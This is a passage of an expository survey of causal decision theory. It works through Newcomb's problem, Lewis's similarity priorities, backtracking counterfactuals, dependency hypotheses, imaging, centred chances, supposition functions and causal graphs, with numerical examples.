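EDT compares the one-box figure in the top row, $990,000, with the two-box figure in the bottom row, $11,000. A causalist objects that this comparison relies on a different opinion about what is in the box for each option, when the agent has only one opinion at a time.

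Some philosophers who are unsure about one-boxing when the predictor is 99% reliable think it is plainly right when the predictor is certain to be correct, since the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Sobel replied that certainty makes no difference, because an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

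### How to judge nearness

The calculation assumes that in the nearest world where the agent chooses differently, the opaque box holds what it actually holds. But in that world the prediction is mistaken. A world where the predictor is right and the box's contents are different might seem at least as similar to the actual one. If that world were the nearest, the credences in the formula would change, and so would the result. Stalnaker's truth condition doesn't determine which of the two worlds is nearer.

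Lewis at first said that nearness is overall similarity, in the ordinary sense. Kit Fine objected with an example about Richard Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world laid waste by war. In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with a list of priorities:

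1. Avoid large, widespread violations of natural law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to similarities that fall short of a perfect match.

The short circuit requires an extra violation of law and buys only an imperfect resemblance afterwards, so the world with the war is nearer. In Newcomb's problem, the list favours a world that matches ours perfectly until just before the choice and then departs from it through a small violation. The prediction belongs to the period of perfect match, so it stays as it was. (If the actual laws are deterministic, these violations cause difficulties of their own, which McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, tries to resolve.)

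Lewis chose the priorities on his list because they give the right truth values for ordinary counterfactuals. That is a weak reason for an agent to rely on them when a million dollars is at stake. Paul Horwich, who favours taking one box, asked why we should have evolved "such a baroque notion" of dependence.

### The man on the roof

People don't always hold the past fixed in ordinary speech either. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adapts an example from Frank Jackson. A man stands on top of a high building with no safety net below. A companion says that if the man jumped, he would die. The man replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net, and he would live.

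Both remarks seem true, but the man could not have both died and lived. The usual explanation is that the speakers hold different things fixed. The companion holds the empty pavement fixed and changes what the man does. The man holds fixed his wish to stay alive, and works out what would have had to be different for him to jump while still wanting to live. His conditional is a backtracking counterfactual, one that changes the past to explain how its "if" part came about. Jackson himself thought the man had confused an indicative conditional with a counterfactual, and that his remark is false as a counterfactual.

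Gallow calls the companion's kind of conditional a causal counterfactual. It holds fixed everything that the "if" part does not causally influence. The man needs this kind when deciding whether to jump, because if he put his own conditional into Stalnaker's formula, he would calculate that jumping is perfectly safe.

However, the man can see there is no net. An evidential decision theorist would also tell him to stay where he is, because even supposing he jumps, his credence that there is a net is close to zero. So the example counts against backtracking that overrides what the agent already knows. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so a one-boxer can hold that backtracking is harmless there.

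### Backtracking to one box

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and that an agent has taken both boxes and gone home with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that many of us can hear both of these as true:

- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so she would have got $1,000,000.
- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take both, so she would have got nothing.

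Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, used the backtracking reading to argue for taking one box. On this reading, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent has credence 0.99 that she would find the million if she took one box, and 0.01 that she would find it if she took both. EDT uses the same weights, so Stalnaker's formula gives the same result as EDT. The backtracking reading is attractive because the agent is almost certain that her choice and the prediction will match. On the causal reading, if she expects to take both boxes and asks what would happen if she took only one, she has to imagine a world where the predictor was wrong. Yet she is almost certain that if she does take one box, the predictor will have been right.

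Causalists can accept this last point, because it is an indicative conditional. It tells the agent what to expect on learning that she takes one box, and nobody disputes that this would be good news. Lewis thought the whole disagreement was that indicative conditionals persuade one-boxers and counterfactuals persuade two-boxers. On that view, Horgan's reading uses the grammar of supposing a change but actually supposes the choice as news, much as Jackson thought the man on the roof did. But this view only describes the choice between the two readings and gives a one-boxer no reason to switch.

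Critics also argued that Gibbard and Harper were not entitled to their result. Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper gave to the conditionals, and concluded that their method does not adequately represent rational choice. Dorst's paper develops a challenge of this kind in detail. Gibbard and Harper define a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain given one act just in case it would obtain given the other. They take the million to pass this test, because it is already in the box or it isn't. Dorst argues that it fails:

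1. The predictor is reliable not only in the actual world but in nearby ones too.
2. The agent might easily take one box, so some nearby world is one where she does.
3. In the nearest such world the predictor is right, so the million is there.
4. By the same reasoning, in the nearest world where she takes both boxes, the million is not there.
5. So whether the million would be there differs between the two acts.

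If the predictor is right in every nearby world, Gibbard and Harper's own formula favours taking one box, by 100 to 10 on Dorst's utilities. The argument depends on that condition, which Dorst defends by asking how an agent could believe that the predictor is wrong in many nearby worlds and still be confident that she isn't in one of them.

A causalist can answer that the argument uses "nearby" in two senses. The agent's confidence depends on the worlds that may be actual for all she knows, and in nearly all of them her choice comes from the character and circumstances the predictor studied. A causal counterfactual concerns a world where only her choice is different, while her character, her circumstances and the prediction are as they actually are. The predictor's record consists of choices that arose in the usual way, so it gives no reason to think the prediction would be right in that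 world.

Dorst also attacks the definition of causal independence directly. Suppose that today is his only chance to visit the zoo. If he went, it would have been true a year ago that he was one year away from going, and if he stayed at home, it would not have been true. By Gibbard and Harper's test, this fact about last year is therefore not causally independent of his choice, though nothing he does today can cause anything last year. The definition does need a restriction, because the supposed fact about last year is only today's visit under another description. Lewis, for example, applied his notion of causal dependence only to distinct events. But this restriction doesn't help the one-boxer, because the million dollars being in the box is distinct from the act of taking it.

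*Two-boxing is irrational* says that an agent who has not yet decided can naturally say "if I were to take one box, I would get a million", but that it would be bizarre for her to say "if I were to take one box, I would get nothing". Ordinary usage therefore gives the causal reading little support. The paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that reading anyway, but objects to the aim it gives the two-boxer, which is to get more than she would have got by taking one box. It argues that an aim of that form justifies an act only if the agent's beliefs turn it into an aim she can state without "would".

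A dealmaker who wants to do better than his rival would have done, and believes the rival would have made $1 million, aims to make more than $1 million. This rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. Similarly, an agent who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone, so she aims to get more than nothing. But this aim gives her no reason to prefer both boxes, because all her evidence suggests that if she takes only the opaque box, she will get $1 million.

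The final step again relies on an indicative conditional. Two-boxers will say that if the agent believes the box is empty, she should value it as an empty box. They can also reject the principle about aims. Choosing means preferring one act to others that one does not perform, so it is unsurprising that the reason for a choice should include what those other acts would have brought about.

John Martin Fischer argued that the dispute about backtracking is irrelevant to whether one should take both boxes. He claimed that a two-boxer can grant that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently, and still take both boxes because that option dominates. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this defence fails. Even if it succeeded, it would not help Stalnaker's version of CDT, because someone who accepts the backtracking conditionals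 and uses their probabilities as weights will find that taking one box is better.

### Causing a result and making a difference to it

Stalnaker's formula does not contain the word "cause". Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that this is an advantage and that the theory should not be called causal. In one of his examples, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that is certain to break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing is worth −1. The window would break whatever you did, so by Stalnaker's formula throwing has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9 and not throwing has 10, so you should not throw.

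Suppose we instead weighted each outcome by your credence that the act would *cause* it. Your throw would certainly cause the window to break, so throwing still comes to 9. Not throwing would not cause the window to break, at least if omissions aren't causes, so not throwing comes to 0. By this formula you should throw, which is absurd.

Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, studies a formula of this kind and finds a case where following it not only wastes effort but makes the desired outcome less likely. Suzy wants a bottle broken. She is throwing badly today and Billy is throwing well, but Billy will throw only if she doesn't. To add some numbers, suppose she would hit the bottle with probability 0.3 and Billy with 0.9. If she cares only about whether the bottle breaks, she should let Billy throw. But if her standing aside does not count as causing the bottle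 to break, a formula that assigns value only to outcomes she causes recommends throwing.

These examples come from the study of causation, where they are a problem for counterfactual theories. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) describes a "simple theory" on which one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. The theory fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause cuts off another that would have had the same effect. If you throw your rock, it causes the window to break, even though the window would have broken without it. CDT relies on the same counterfactuals, but it still gives the right advice about the window.

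Hitchcock explained why in a 2013 paper that Gallow quotes. The simple theory fails to capture actual causation, which holds between particular events. We ask about actual causation afterwards, when we want to know whose rock broke the window. A deliberating agent needs to know how the results would vary with what she does. Facts about counterfactual dependence give her this information, and those facts are no less accurate in cases of pre-emption. Hitchcock regards this dependence as a causal relation in its own right, so he has no objection to the name "causal decision theory".

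Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT tells you not to throw. But he thinks this verdict conflicts with the idea behind the theory, which he takes to be that we should judge actions by how likely they are to cause good results. He would instead judge them by which outcomes would be likely if we performed them. He thinks the difference also matters in cases involving deterministic laws and in cases where an act is itself part of what the agent wants. To illustrate the second kind, suppose you have an hour before dinner and would enjoy a walk. You would also like cake for dessert rather than jello, but somebody has already made the dessert. Going for a walk does not cause you to go for a walk, so a theory that counted only the effects of an act would ignore the one thing that you both control and care about.

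Gallow replies that no founder of CDT held such a theory. An outcome in a decision table includes both the act and the state. Suppose that walking and getting cake is worth 4, walking and getting jello is worth 2, staying at home and getting cake is worth 2, and staying at home and getting jello is worth 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, Lewis's version of CDT gives walking an expected utility of (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and staying at home an expected utility of (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

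Gallow also goes through the original texts. Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, used the same formula that Hedden prefers. Lewis built his version from counterfactuals about chances, and James Joyce called decision making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor". Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, but he accepted a counterfactual version of his theory once he had specified what they hold fixed. Some of these writers loosely described the theory as being about what an act causes, but they wrote much more often about what the agent can influence or control.

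According to Gallow, the theory is causal because it is about influence. In the window case, your throw would cause the breaking, and you would be to blame for it. But *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* the window breaks, so the breaking is outside your control and should not affect your choice. The founders also chose the name "causal" because they disagreed about how to analyse influence, and the word left room for people who did not want to use counterfactuals.

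Gallow has the stronger case about the history, and Hedden's view differs little from that of most of the founders. Hedden describes his disagreement with Joyce as only terminological. The window case shows that an agent should not care about actual causation for its own sake, but it doesn't show that she can do without the notion of influence. She still has to exclude backtracking, and the obvious way to do that is to hold fixed whatever her choice does not influence. Kment does this explicitly in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, judging an option by worlds that match the actual one in every fact that the decision does not causally affect.

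Lewis could not use that rule. He wanted to explain causal dependence in terms of counterfactuals, so he offered his list of priorities as a way to judge nearness without mentioning causes. An example from Sidney Morgenbesser suggests that the list is not enough. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin then lands heads. Surely you would have won if you had taken the bet. But a world where you bet stops matching the actual world perfectly before the coin lands. If the coin lands heads there too, that is only a partial resemblance, to which the list gives little or no weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. We can resolve them by holding fixed whatever your bet does not influence, including how the coin lands, but then we can no longer use counterfactuals to explain what influence is.

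## Dependency hypotheses and imaging

Stalnaker's formula works only if some particular outcome would result from each option, and Gallow gives an example of how it can fail otherwise. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails. On Lewis's view of coins that nobody tosses, it is false that the coin would land heads if you bet, and also false that it would land tails. If you are sure of this, your credence in each conditional is zero. The expected utility of betting is then 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0, the same as for declining, so the formula permits you to pay $100 for a chance to win $1.

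Gallow takes both conditionals to be false in every world. On Lewis's account, one of them is true in any world where you do bet, because the nearest world where you bet is then the actual one. This hardly helps, because if your credence that you will bet is 0.1, your credence in each conditional is only 0.05, and the value of betting comes to −9.95. An expected loss of about $100 counts as a loss of about $10 merely because you don't expect to bet. On Stalnaker's own view of such coins, you can be certain that one of the conditionals is true, but that doesn't give you the separate credences in "I would win" and "I would lose" that the formula needs.

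### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis's remedy was to put the causal information into the states. He defined a dependency hypothesis as a complete specification of how the agent's present choice does or doesn't influence each of the things she cares about. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and she usually doesn't know which. If the hypotheses are K₁ to Kₙ, then

EU(A) = Cr(K₁)·Des(A & K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ)·Des(A & Kₙ)

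Here Des is Jeffrey's desirability, so within each hypothesis the agent averages just as an evidential decision theorist would. But Lewis weights each hypothesis K by her present credence in it, Cr(K), whereas Jeffrey would use Cr(K | A), her credence in K given that she chooses A.

The student in bed has three dependency hypotheses: he would pass whatever he did (0.2), he would pass only if he studied (0.7), and he would fail whatever he did (0.1). The expected utility of studying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These are the same figures he got before.

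For the coin, Lewis used chances, which are objective probabilities such as a fair coin's 1/2 chance of landing heads. He thought there is a fact about what the coin's chance of landing heads would be, even if there is no fact about how it would land. He therefore took a dependency hypothesis to be a list of counterfactuals, one for each option, stating the chances that option would produce. If you are certain that the coin is fair, only one hypothesis has nonzero probability, and the expected value of betting is 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5.

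An agent may also be unsure of the chances. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, describes a coin that we know is biased 2:1, though we think it equally likely to favour heads or tails. Our credence in heads is 1/2, but the chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose a bet on this coin wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Its expected value in dollars is 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 if the coin favours heads and 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3 if it favours tails. The average of these two values is 0.5.

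These sums assume that on each hypothesis the agent's credence in heads equals the chance of heads. Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle. It requires an agent to match her credences to the chances unless she has evidence, such as news from the future, that bears on the result other than through its chance.

### Skyrms's K-expectation

Skyrms reached a similar formula without starting from counterfactuals. He divided the facts that matter into those the agent can't influence and those she may be able to. Let each K be a full specification of the causally relevant factors outside her influence at the time of decision, and each C a specification of factors that she may influence. For each K, she works out

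Cr(C₁ | A & K)·U(A & C₁ & K) + … + Cr(Cₘ | A & K)·U(A & Cₘ & K)

and then averages the results, using her credences in the Ks as weights. Skyrms called this average the option's K-expectation.

Armendt applies the formula to an example named after the statistician R. A. Fisher. An agent believes that smoking is harmless but that a gene she may have tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She would enjoy a cigarette, which is worth 2 to her, while cancer is worth −1,000. With Armendt's credences, the results are roughly as follows:

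| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value by Jeffrey's formula | −738 | −260 |
| Expected value if she has the gene | −843 | −845 |
| Expected value if she lacks it | −153 | −155 |

Smoking is better by about 2 whether or not she has the gene, so it has the higher K-expectation whatever her credence that she has it. Jeffrey's formula favours refraining because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. The lecture text *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports the evidentialist reply that, in a realistic case, the gene would cause smoking by causing a desire to smoke. An agent who already feels that desire learns nothing more about her genes by lighting the cigarette, so EDT also permits smoking. This reply defends EDT's verdict in realistic cases but doesn't apply to the agent whose credences are in the table.

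### Choosing the wrong states

Lewis's formula and Skyrms's both give wrong answers if the agent chooses the wrong partition. Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, borrows an example from Joyce. You park in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" your car for $10. People who refuse come back to smashed windshields, which cost $400 to replace. Suppose your credence that your windshield will be smashed is p. If you use "smashed" and "not smashed" as the Ks, the value of paying is −400p − 10 and the value of refusing is −400p, so refusing comes out $10 better whatever p is.

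Whether the windshield gets smashed depends on whether you pay, so "smashed" isn't a dependency hypothesis. Suppose you have credence 0.95 that the windshield will be smashed if and only if you refuse, and 0.05 that it is safe either way. Paying then has an expected value of −10, and refusing has an expected value of 0.95 × (−400) + 0.05 × 0 = −380.

A partition can also be too coarse. In the extreme case, the agent uses a single K that is true in every world. Her credence in it is 1 and Des(A & K) equals Des(A), so Lewis's formula reduces to Jeffrey's, which favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The Ks must separate the possibilities that the agent can't influence, but not those she can.

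The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this asks too much of the agent. To find the right partition, she has to understand what is outside her influence and what is causally relevant to her acts, and Skyrms had given no general method for finding it. Armendt accepts that she must choose carefully, but regards this as an ordinary empirical task. If she is unsure of the causal facts, she can include competing causal hypotheses in the partition. For example, the smoker could have one K on which smoking causes cancer and two on which only the gene does, one where the smoker has the gene and one where the smoker lacks it. Armendt also states conditions on an agent's preferences that are sufficient for a partition to be the right one for her. This answers the objection that nobody could apply the theory, though the agent still has to supply her own opinions about what influences what.

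### Imaging

Sobel and Joyce put the causal information into the agent's credences instead of the states. They used imaging, which Lewis had introduced in his work on Stalnaker's conditionals. To image on A, the agent takes her credence in each world and moves it to the nearest world where A is true. If A is already true in a world, its credence stays where it is. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors generalised the procedure so that a world's credence can be divided among several A-worlds. In symbols,

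Crᴬ(X) = Cr(w₁)·s₁(X) + … + Cr(wₙ)·sₙ(X)

where s₁(X) is the share of world w₁'s credence that goes to worlds where X is true. The agent then ranks each option by the average utility of the worlds, using these imaged credences as weights.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. She can sort the worlds into four kinds, treat each kind as a single world, and suppose that she takes both boxes:

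| Kind of world | Present credence | Conditioned on two boxes | Imaged on two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, opaque box empty | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, opaque box empty | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

When she conditions on taking both boxes, she discards the one-box worlds and scales up the rest, so her credence that the million is there falls to 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. When she images, she moves the credence of each one-box world to a two-box world where the opaque box has the same contents. This adds the 0.495 in the first row to the 0.005 in the third, so her credence that the million is there stays at 0.5. Imaging on taking one box also gives 0.5. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, and taking one has an expected value of $500,000. *Lecture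 3* (Briggs 2014) makes the same comparison for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Conditioning then gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, while the causal calculation still gives $500,000 and $501,000.

The result depends on which two-box world counts as nearest to each one-box world. Suppose we hold fixed whether the predictor is right, instead of what the opaque box contains. The 0.495 then goes to the world where the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty, and the 0.005 from the second row goes to the world where she takes both and finds the million. Her imaged credence in the million is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, the same as when she conditions on taking both boxes. Holding the predictor's accuracy fixed is another form of the backtracking reading, so an agent who images follows CDT only if she holds fixed what her choice doesn't influence.

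After imaging, however, the agent can divide up the possibilities as she likes. Jeffrey's formula has a property called partition invariance, meaning that it gives the same answer for every partition. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas lack this property, but Sobel and Joyce recover it by applying Jeffrey's averaging rule to the imaged credences. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer preferred the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". After imaging on taking both boxes, each has credence 0.5, because the prediction is right if the opaque box is empty and wrong if it holds the million. Taking both boxes is again worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000. The car owner can likewise return to "smashed" and "not smashed", which have credences 0 and 1 after imaging on paying, and 0.95 and 0.05 after imaging on refusing.

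If a column leaves open something the agent cares about, she must also use imaged credences to average within it. With imaging, even a single column covering every world gives $501,000 for taking both boxes, whereas Lewis's formula gives $11,000, the same as EDT. The agent no longer needs causal opinions to choose the right columns, but she needs the same opinions to decide where to move each world's credence.

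### When the formulas agree

Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Gallow's proofs show which assumptions would make him right. The versions differ in how much has to be determinate:

| Version | Source of the weights | What must be determinate |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | Credences in conditionals about outcomes | The outcome each option would have |
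| Lewis; Skyrms | Credences in dependency hypotheses | The chances each option would produce |
| Sobel; Joyce | Imaged credences | Neither |

Stalnaker's formula agrees with Lewis's if each option would have a determinate outcome, and each outcome consists of an act and a state and settles everything the agent cares about. Each dependency hypothesis then lists the outcome that each option would have. The agent's credence that option A would lead to outcome O is the sum of her credences in the hypotheses that pair A with O. The two formulas therefore add up the same products in a different order, which is why the student got the same figures from both.

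Lewis's and Skyrms's partitions may hold different amounts fixed, so that one splits a hypothesis K into two parts and the other does not. The split makes no difference if K and the act together already determine the chances and the agent's credences follow those chances. The act is then equally desirable given either part, and the weights of the parts add up to the weight of K.

These formulas agree with Sobel's and Joyce's only if imaging divides each world's credence according to the chances that the option would have produced there. For example, if you decline to bet on a fair coin in some world, imaging on betting moves half of that world's credence to a world where you bet and win, and half to one where you bet and lose. The agent must also have no evidence about the future that bypasses the chances.

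Joyce doubted that the required chances always exist. Suppose you were to have one more child than you ever actually do. Joyce held that there is no determinate chance that she would become a dentist, because the actual facts don't make any assignment reasonable. In such cases he required only that the imaged credence fall within certain limits. If your credence is 0.6 that the chance of her becoming a dentist would be 0.1, and 0.4 that there would be no determinate chance, your imaged credence that she would become one must be between 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Lewis also had misgivings about assuming determinate chances, but said he would deal with the problem if it arose.

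### Letters about centred chances

In a 1982 paper, Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that Lewis had been too quick to treat Sobel's theory as equivalent to his own. Lewis replied with a letter of three typed pages, and Rabinowicz sent back thirteen handwritten pages but never received a reply. He published extracts from both letters in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009).

Lewis's theory faces a difficulty because Des(A & K) is defined only if the agent's credence in A & K is above zero. Lewis therefore assumed that she is never completely certain that such a combination is false, and he thought such certainty would be objectionable anyway. Sobel's theory doesn't need this assumption, because the credence of a world where A is false can move to a world where A is true even if K is false there. Lewis's assumption doesn't solve the problem when A and K are incompatible, since the agent's credence in A &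 K should then be zero.

The difficulty becomes serious if chances are centred. Lewis's counterfactuals are centred in the sense that if you bet and win, then you would win if you bet. If chances worked the same way, the chance of winning given that you bet would be 1 in any world where you bet and win, and 0 in any world where you bet and lose. Suppose that in some world you decline to bet, and the chance of winning if you had bet would have been 1/2. Sobel's equivalent of the dependency hypothesis that holds in this world is the set of all worlds with the same chances. No world where you bet can belong to this set, because the chance there would be 1 or 0. So betting is incompatible with the hypothesis, and Lewis's formula gives it no value.

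Lewis replied that chances are not centred. A fair coin that is about to land heads would land heads if tossed, but it still has a 50% chance of landing tails. Rabinowicz objected that Sobel had allowed centred chances as a reasonable view, which Lewis's reduction made incoherent. In *The faulty signal problem*, Listwa (2018) adds a new case in which Lewis's theory gives no recommendation, and argues that such failures are more widespread than Rabinowicz had recognised. Listwa attributes these failures to Lewis's conditioning within each hypothesis, which, like EDT, treats the agent as producing evidence.

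In his letter, Rabinowicz went further and argued that decision theory should use centred chances, because the expected utility of an act ought to be an expectation of its actual utility. If someone bets on a coin and loses, the bet's actual utility is low, however good the odds were. In a world where the agent does A, the centred chance of a result given A is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In a world where she doesn't do A, it is the ordinary chance of the result conditional on both A and everything that happens there independently of whether she does A.

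His example has two coins. The first lands heads with chance 1/2 and the second with chance 1/3, and the agent wins if they match. Someone will toss the first coin anyway, but the second only if she bets. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. If she declines and the first coin lands heads, she would have won only if the second had also landed heads, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3. If the first coin lands tails, the centred chance is 2/3. Before the toss, these average to 1/2, so centred and ordinary chances give the bet the same expected utility. In Morgenbesser's case, you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. The centred chance that you would have won is 1, which matches the natural verdict.

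They differ when the agent has news from the future, as in a case from Lewis's letter. You can spend all you have on armour, which would greatly improve your chance of surviving a coming battle but leave you penniless. You also have excellent reason to trust a report from the future that you will survive, but you can't tell from it whether you bought the armour. Lewis had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational, and didn't intend his theory to cover such cases.

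Rabinowicz set the value of survival at 100 and of poverty at −10, and the chance of survival at 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. EDT favours saving the money, by 100 to 90, because survival is certain on the news of either act. Lewis's formula would give the same result if he allowed us to apply it. With ordinary chances, Sobel's theory ignores the report and favours the armour, by about 57 to 33. With centred chances, the answer depends on your credence c that you will buy the armour:

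- Buy: 90c + 56.7(1 − c)
- Don't buy: 33.3c + 100(1 − c)

Buying is better if c is above 13/30, or about 0.43. If you are going to buy the armour, you can infer from the report that buying it will work, but not that you would have survived without it. Rabinowicz found it strange for an act's rationality to depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform it, though he noted that this can happen in ordinary cases too.

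Rabinowicz later tried to define a centred chance as the value that the ordinary chance approaches over time. Staffan Angere found a counterexample. A fair coin tossed infinitely many times could land tails every time. The ordinary chance of at least one head would still remain 1 throughout, so the definition would make the centred chance 1 when it should be 0. Rabinowicz admitted that he didn't know how to deal with this, but thought the idea of centred chance clear enough to use without an exact definition.

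### Supposition functions

Conditioning and imaging do the same job. Each starts with an agent's credences and a proposition, and produces the credences she has on the supposition that the proposition is true. Any rule that does this is a supposition function. In Blackwell's formal definition, the only requirement is that worlds where the proposition is false get a credence of zero. If Crᴬ now stands for the credences that any such rule produces on the supposition of A, a decision theory can rank options by

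EU(A) = Crᴬ(w₁)·U(w₁) + … + Crᴬ(wₙ)·U(wₙ)

Calculating an act's expected utility by conditioning on the act gives EDT, and calculating it by a suitable kind of imaging gives CDT. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, recommend this formulation of CDT partly because it resembles what people do when they deliberate. On this formulation, the other versions of CDT are accounts of how to suppose that one performs an act. Setting a variable from outside in a causal model is another such account, and general imaging can represent it too.

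Imaging can't, in general, represent conditioning. It deals with each world separately, so if one person's credences are halfway between two other people's, her imaged credences are also halfway between theirs. Suppose three onlookers are wondering about an agent in Newcomb's problem. Ann has credence 0.9 that the agent takes one box and the million is there, and 0.1 that the agent takes both and the million is there. Ben has credence 0.1 that the agent takes one box and the million is there, and 0.9 that the agent takes both and the opaque box is empty. Carla is halfway between them, with credences of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 in these three possibilities. Imaging on two-boxing, with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, gives Ann credence 1 in the million, Ben 0.1 and Carla 0.55, which is halfway. But conditioning gives Ann 1, Ben 0 and Carla 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Carla ends up closer to Ben because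 he thought two-boxing much more likely than Ann did, so his credences make up most of what remains when one-boxing is ruled out.

Blackwell proves from this that if imaging can represent a supposition function, each option has a fixed value in each world, and its expected utility is the average of those values weighted by the agent's actual credences. Otherwise, no such set of values exists. Rabinowicz's idea that expected utility is an expectation of actual utility therefore fits CDT but not EDT.

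Blackwell's definition also admits absurd rules. One moves all the agent's credence to the best world where she performs the act, so when she supposes that she bets on the coin, she is certain that she would win. In a similar example from Elstein and Williams, Sian supposes that she tries to leap over a tall building and concludes that she would clear it. This is irrational unless she has very unusual beliefs about her muscles or gravity. A theory of supposition needs further requirements to exclude such cases, though Adam Elga has proved that some attractive requirements conflict.

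Elstein and Williams propose that when we suppose a change, our credences should match the chances we expect, conditional on that change. Chances vary over time, so Elstein and Williams also have to say which time's chances to use. Their example is Rhodri, a prisoner in a tower, who could have drugged his guards last night but didn't. By today's chances, an escape attempt would almost certainly fail. By last night's chances, if he attempted an escape today, he would most likely have drugged the guards first, so he would probably succeed.

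The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Just before the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and its chance of being there is the same whichever option we suppose she takes. Before the prediction, that chance was high given that she would take one box and low given that she would take both. If we use those earlier chances in the formula for CDT, it favours taking one box. Elstein and Williams conclude that CDT supports taking both boxes only if the agent uses the chances just before she decides.

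## Acts as interventions, and decisions made with foreknowledge

To use Lewis's formula or imaging, an agent needs opinions about what her choice influences. Statisticians and computer scientists express such opinions as causal models, and since the 1990s some philosophers have used these models to formulate CDT.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A court may order an execution. If it does, a captain signals to two riflemen, who fire if and only if they get the signal. Either shot would kill the prisoner. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

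- Signal = Order
- First shot = Signal
- Second shot = Signal
- Death = the larger of First shot and Second shot

These are structural equations. Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, they run in one direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. We turn them into a causal graph by drawing an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right of its equation. In this example, arrows go from the order to the signal, from the signal to each shot, and from each shot to the death.

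Suppose we learn that the first rifleman fired. We can infer that the captain signalled, that the court gave the order and that the second rifleman fired too. Now suppose the court gives no order, and we ask what would happen if the first rifleman fired anyway. We replace the equation "First shot = Signal" with "First shot = 1" and leave the others alone. There is still no order, no signal and no second shot, but the prisoner dies. This kind of change, called an intervention, sets a variable from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes but still has its usual effects.

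If causes only make their effects more or less likely, we replace the equations with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The main assumption, the Causal Markov Condition, implies that two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have taken account of evidence about a common effect. This last exception causes most of the trouble with foreknowledge.

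### Cutting an arrow in Newcomb's problem

The natural graph for Newcomb's problem starts with the agent's disposition to take one box or two. Arrows run from the disposition to the prediction and the choice, and from each of those to the payoff. No arrow connects the choice and the prediction. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have either disposition, the predictor always detects which one it is, and the agent acts against it 1% of the time. The predictor is then right 99% of the time.

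1. Before the agent chooses, the probability that the predictor expected one box is 0.5.
2. If we learn that she takes one box, we learn something about her disposition. The probability of a one-box prediction rises to 0.99.
3. If we intervene to make her take one box, we delete the arrow from disposition to choice. Her choice is no longer a sign of her disposition, so the probability that she has a one-boxing disposition stays at 0.5.
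4. The arrow from disposition to prediction is still there, so the probability of a one-box prediction also stays at 0.5. It would be 0.5 if we made her take both boxes, too.

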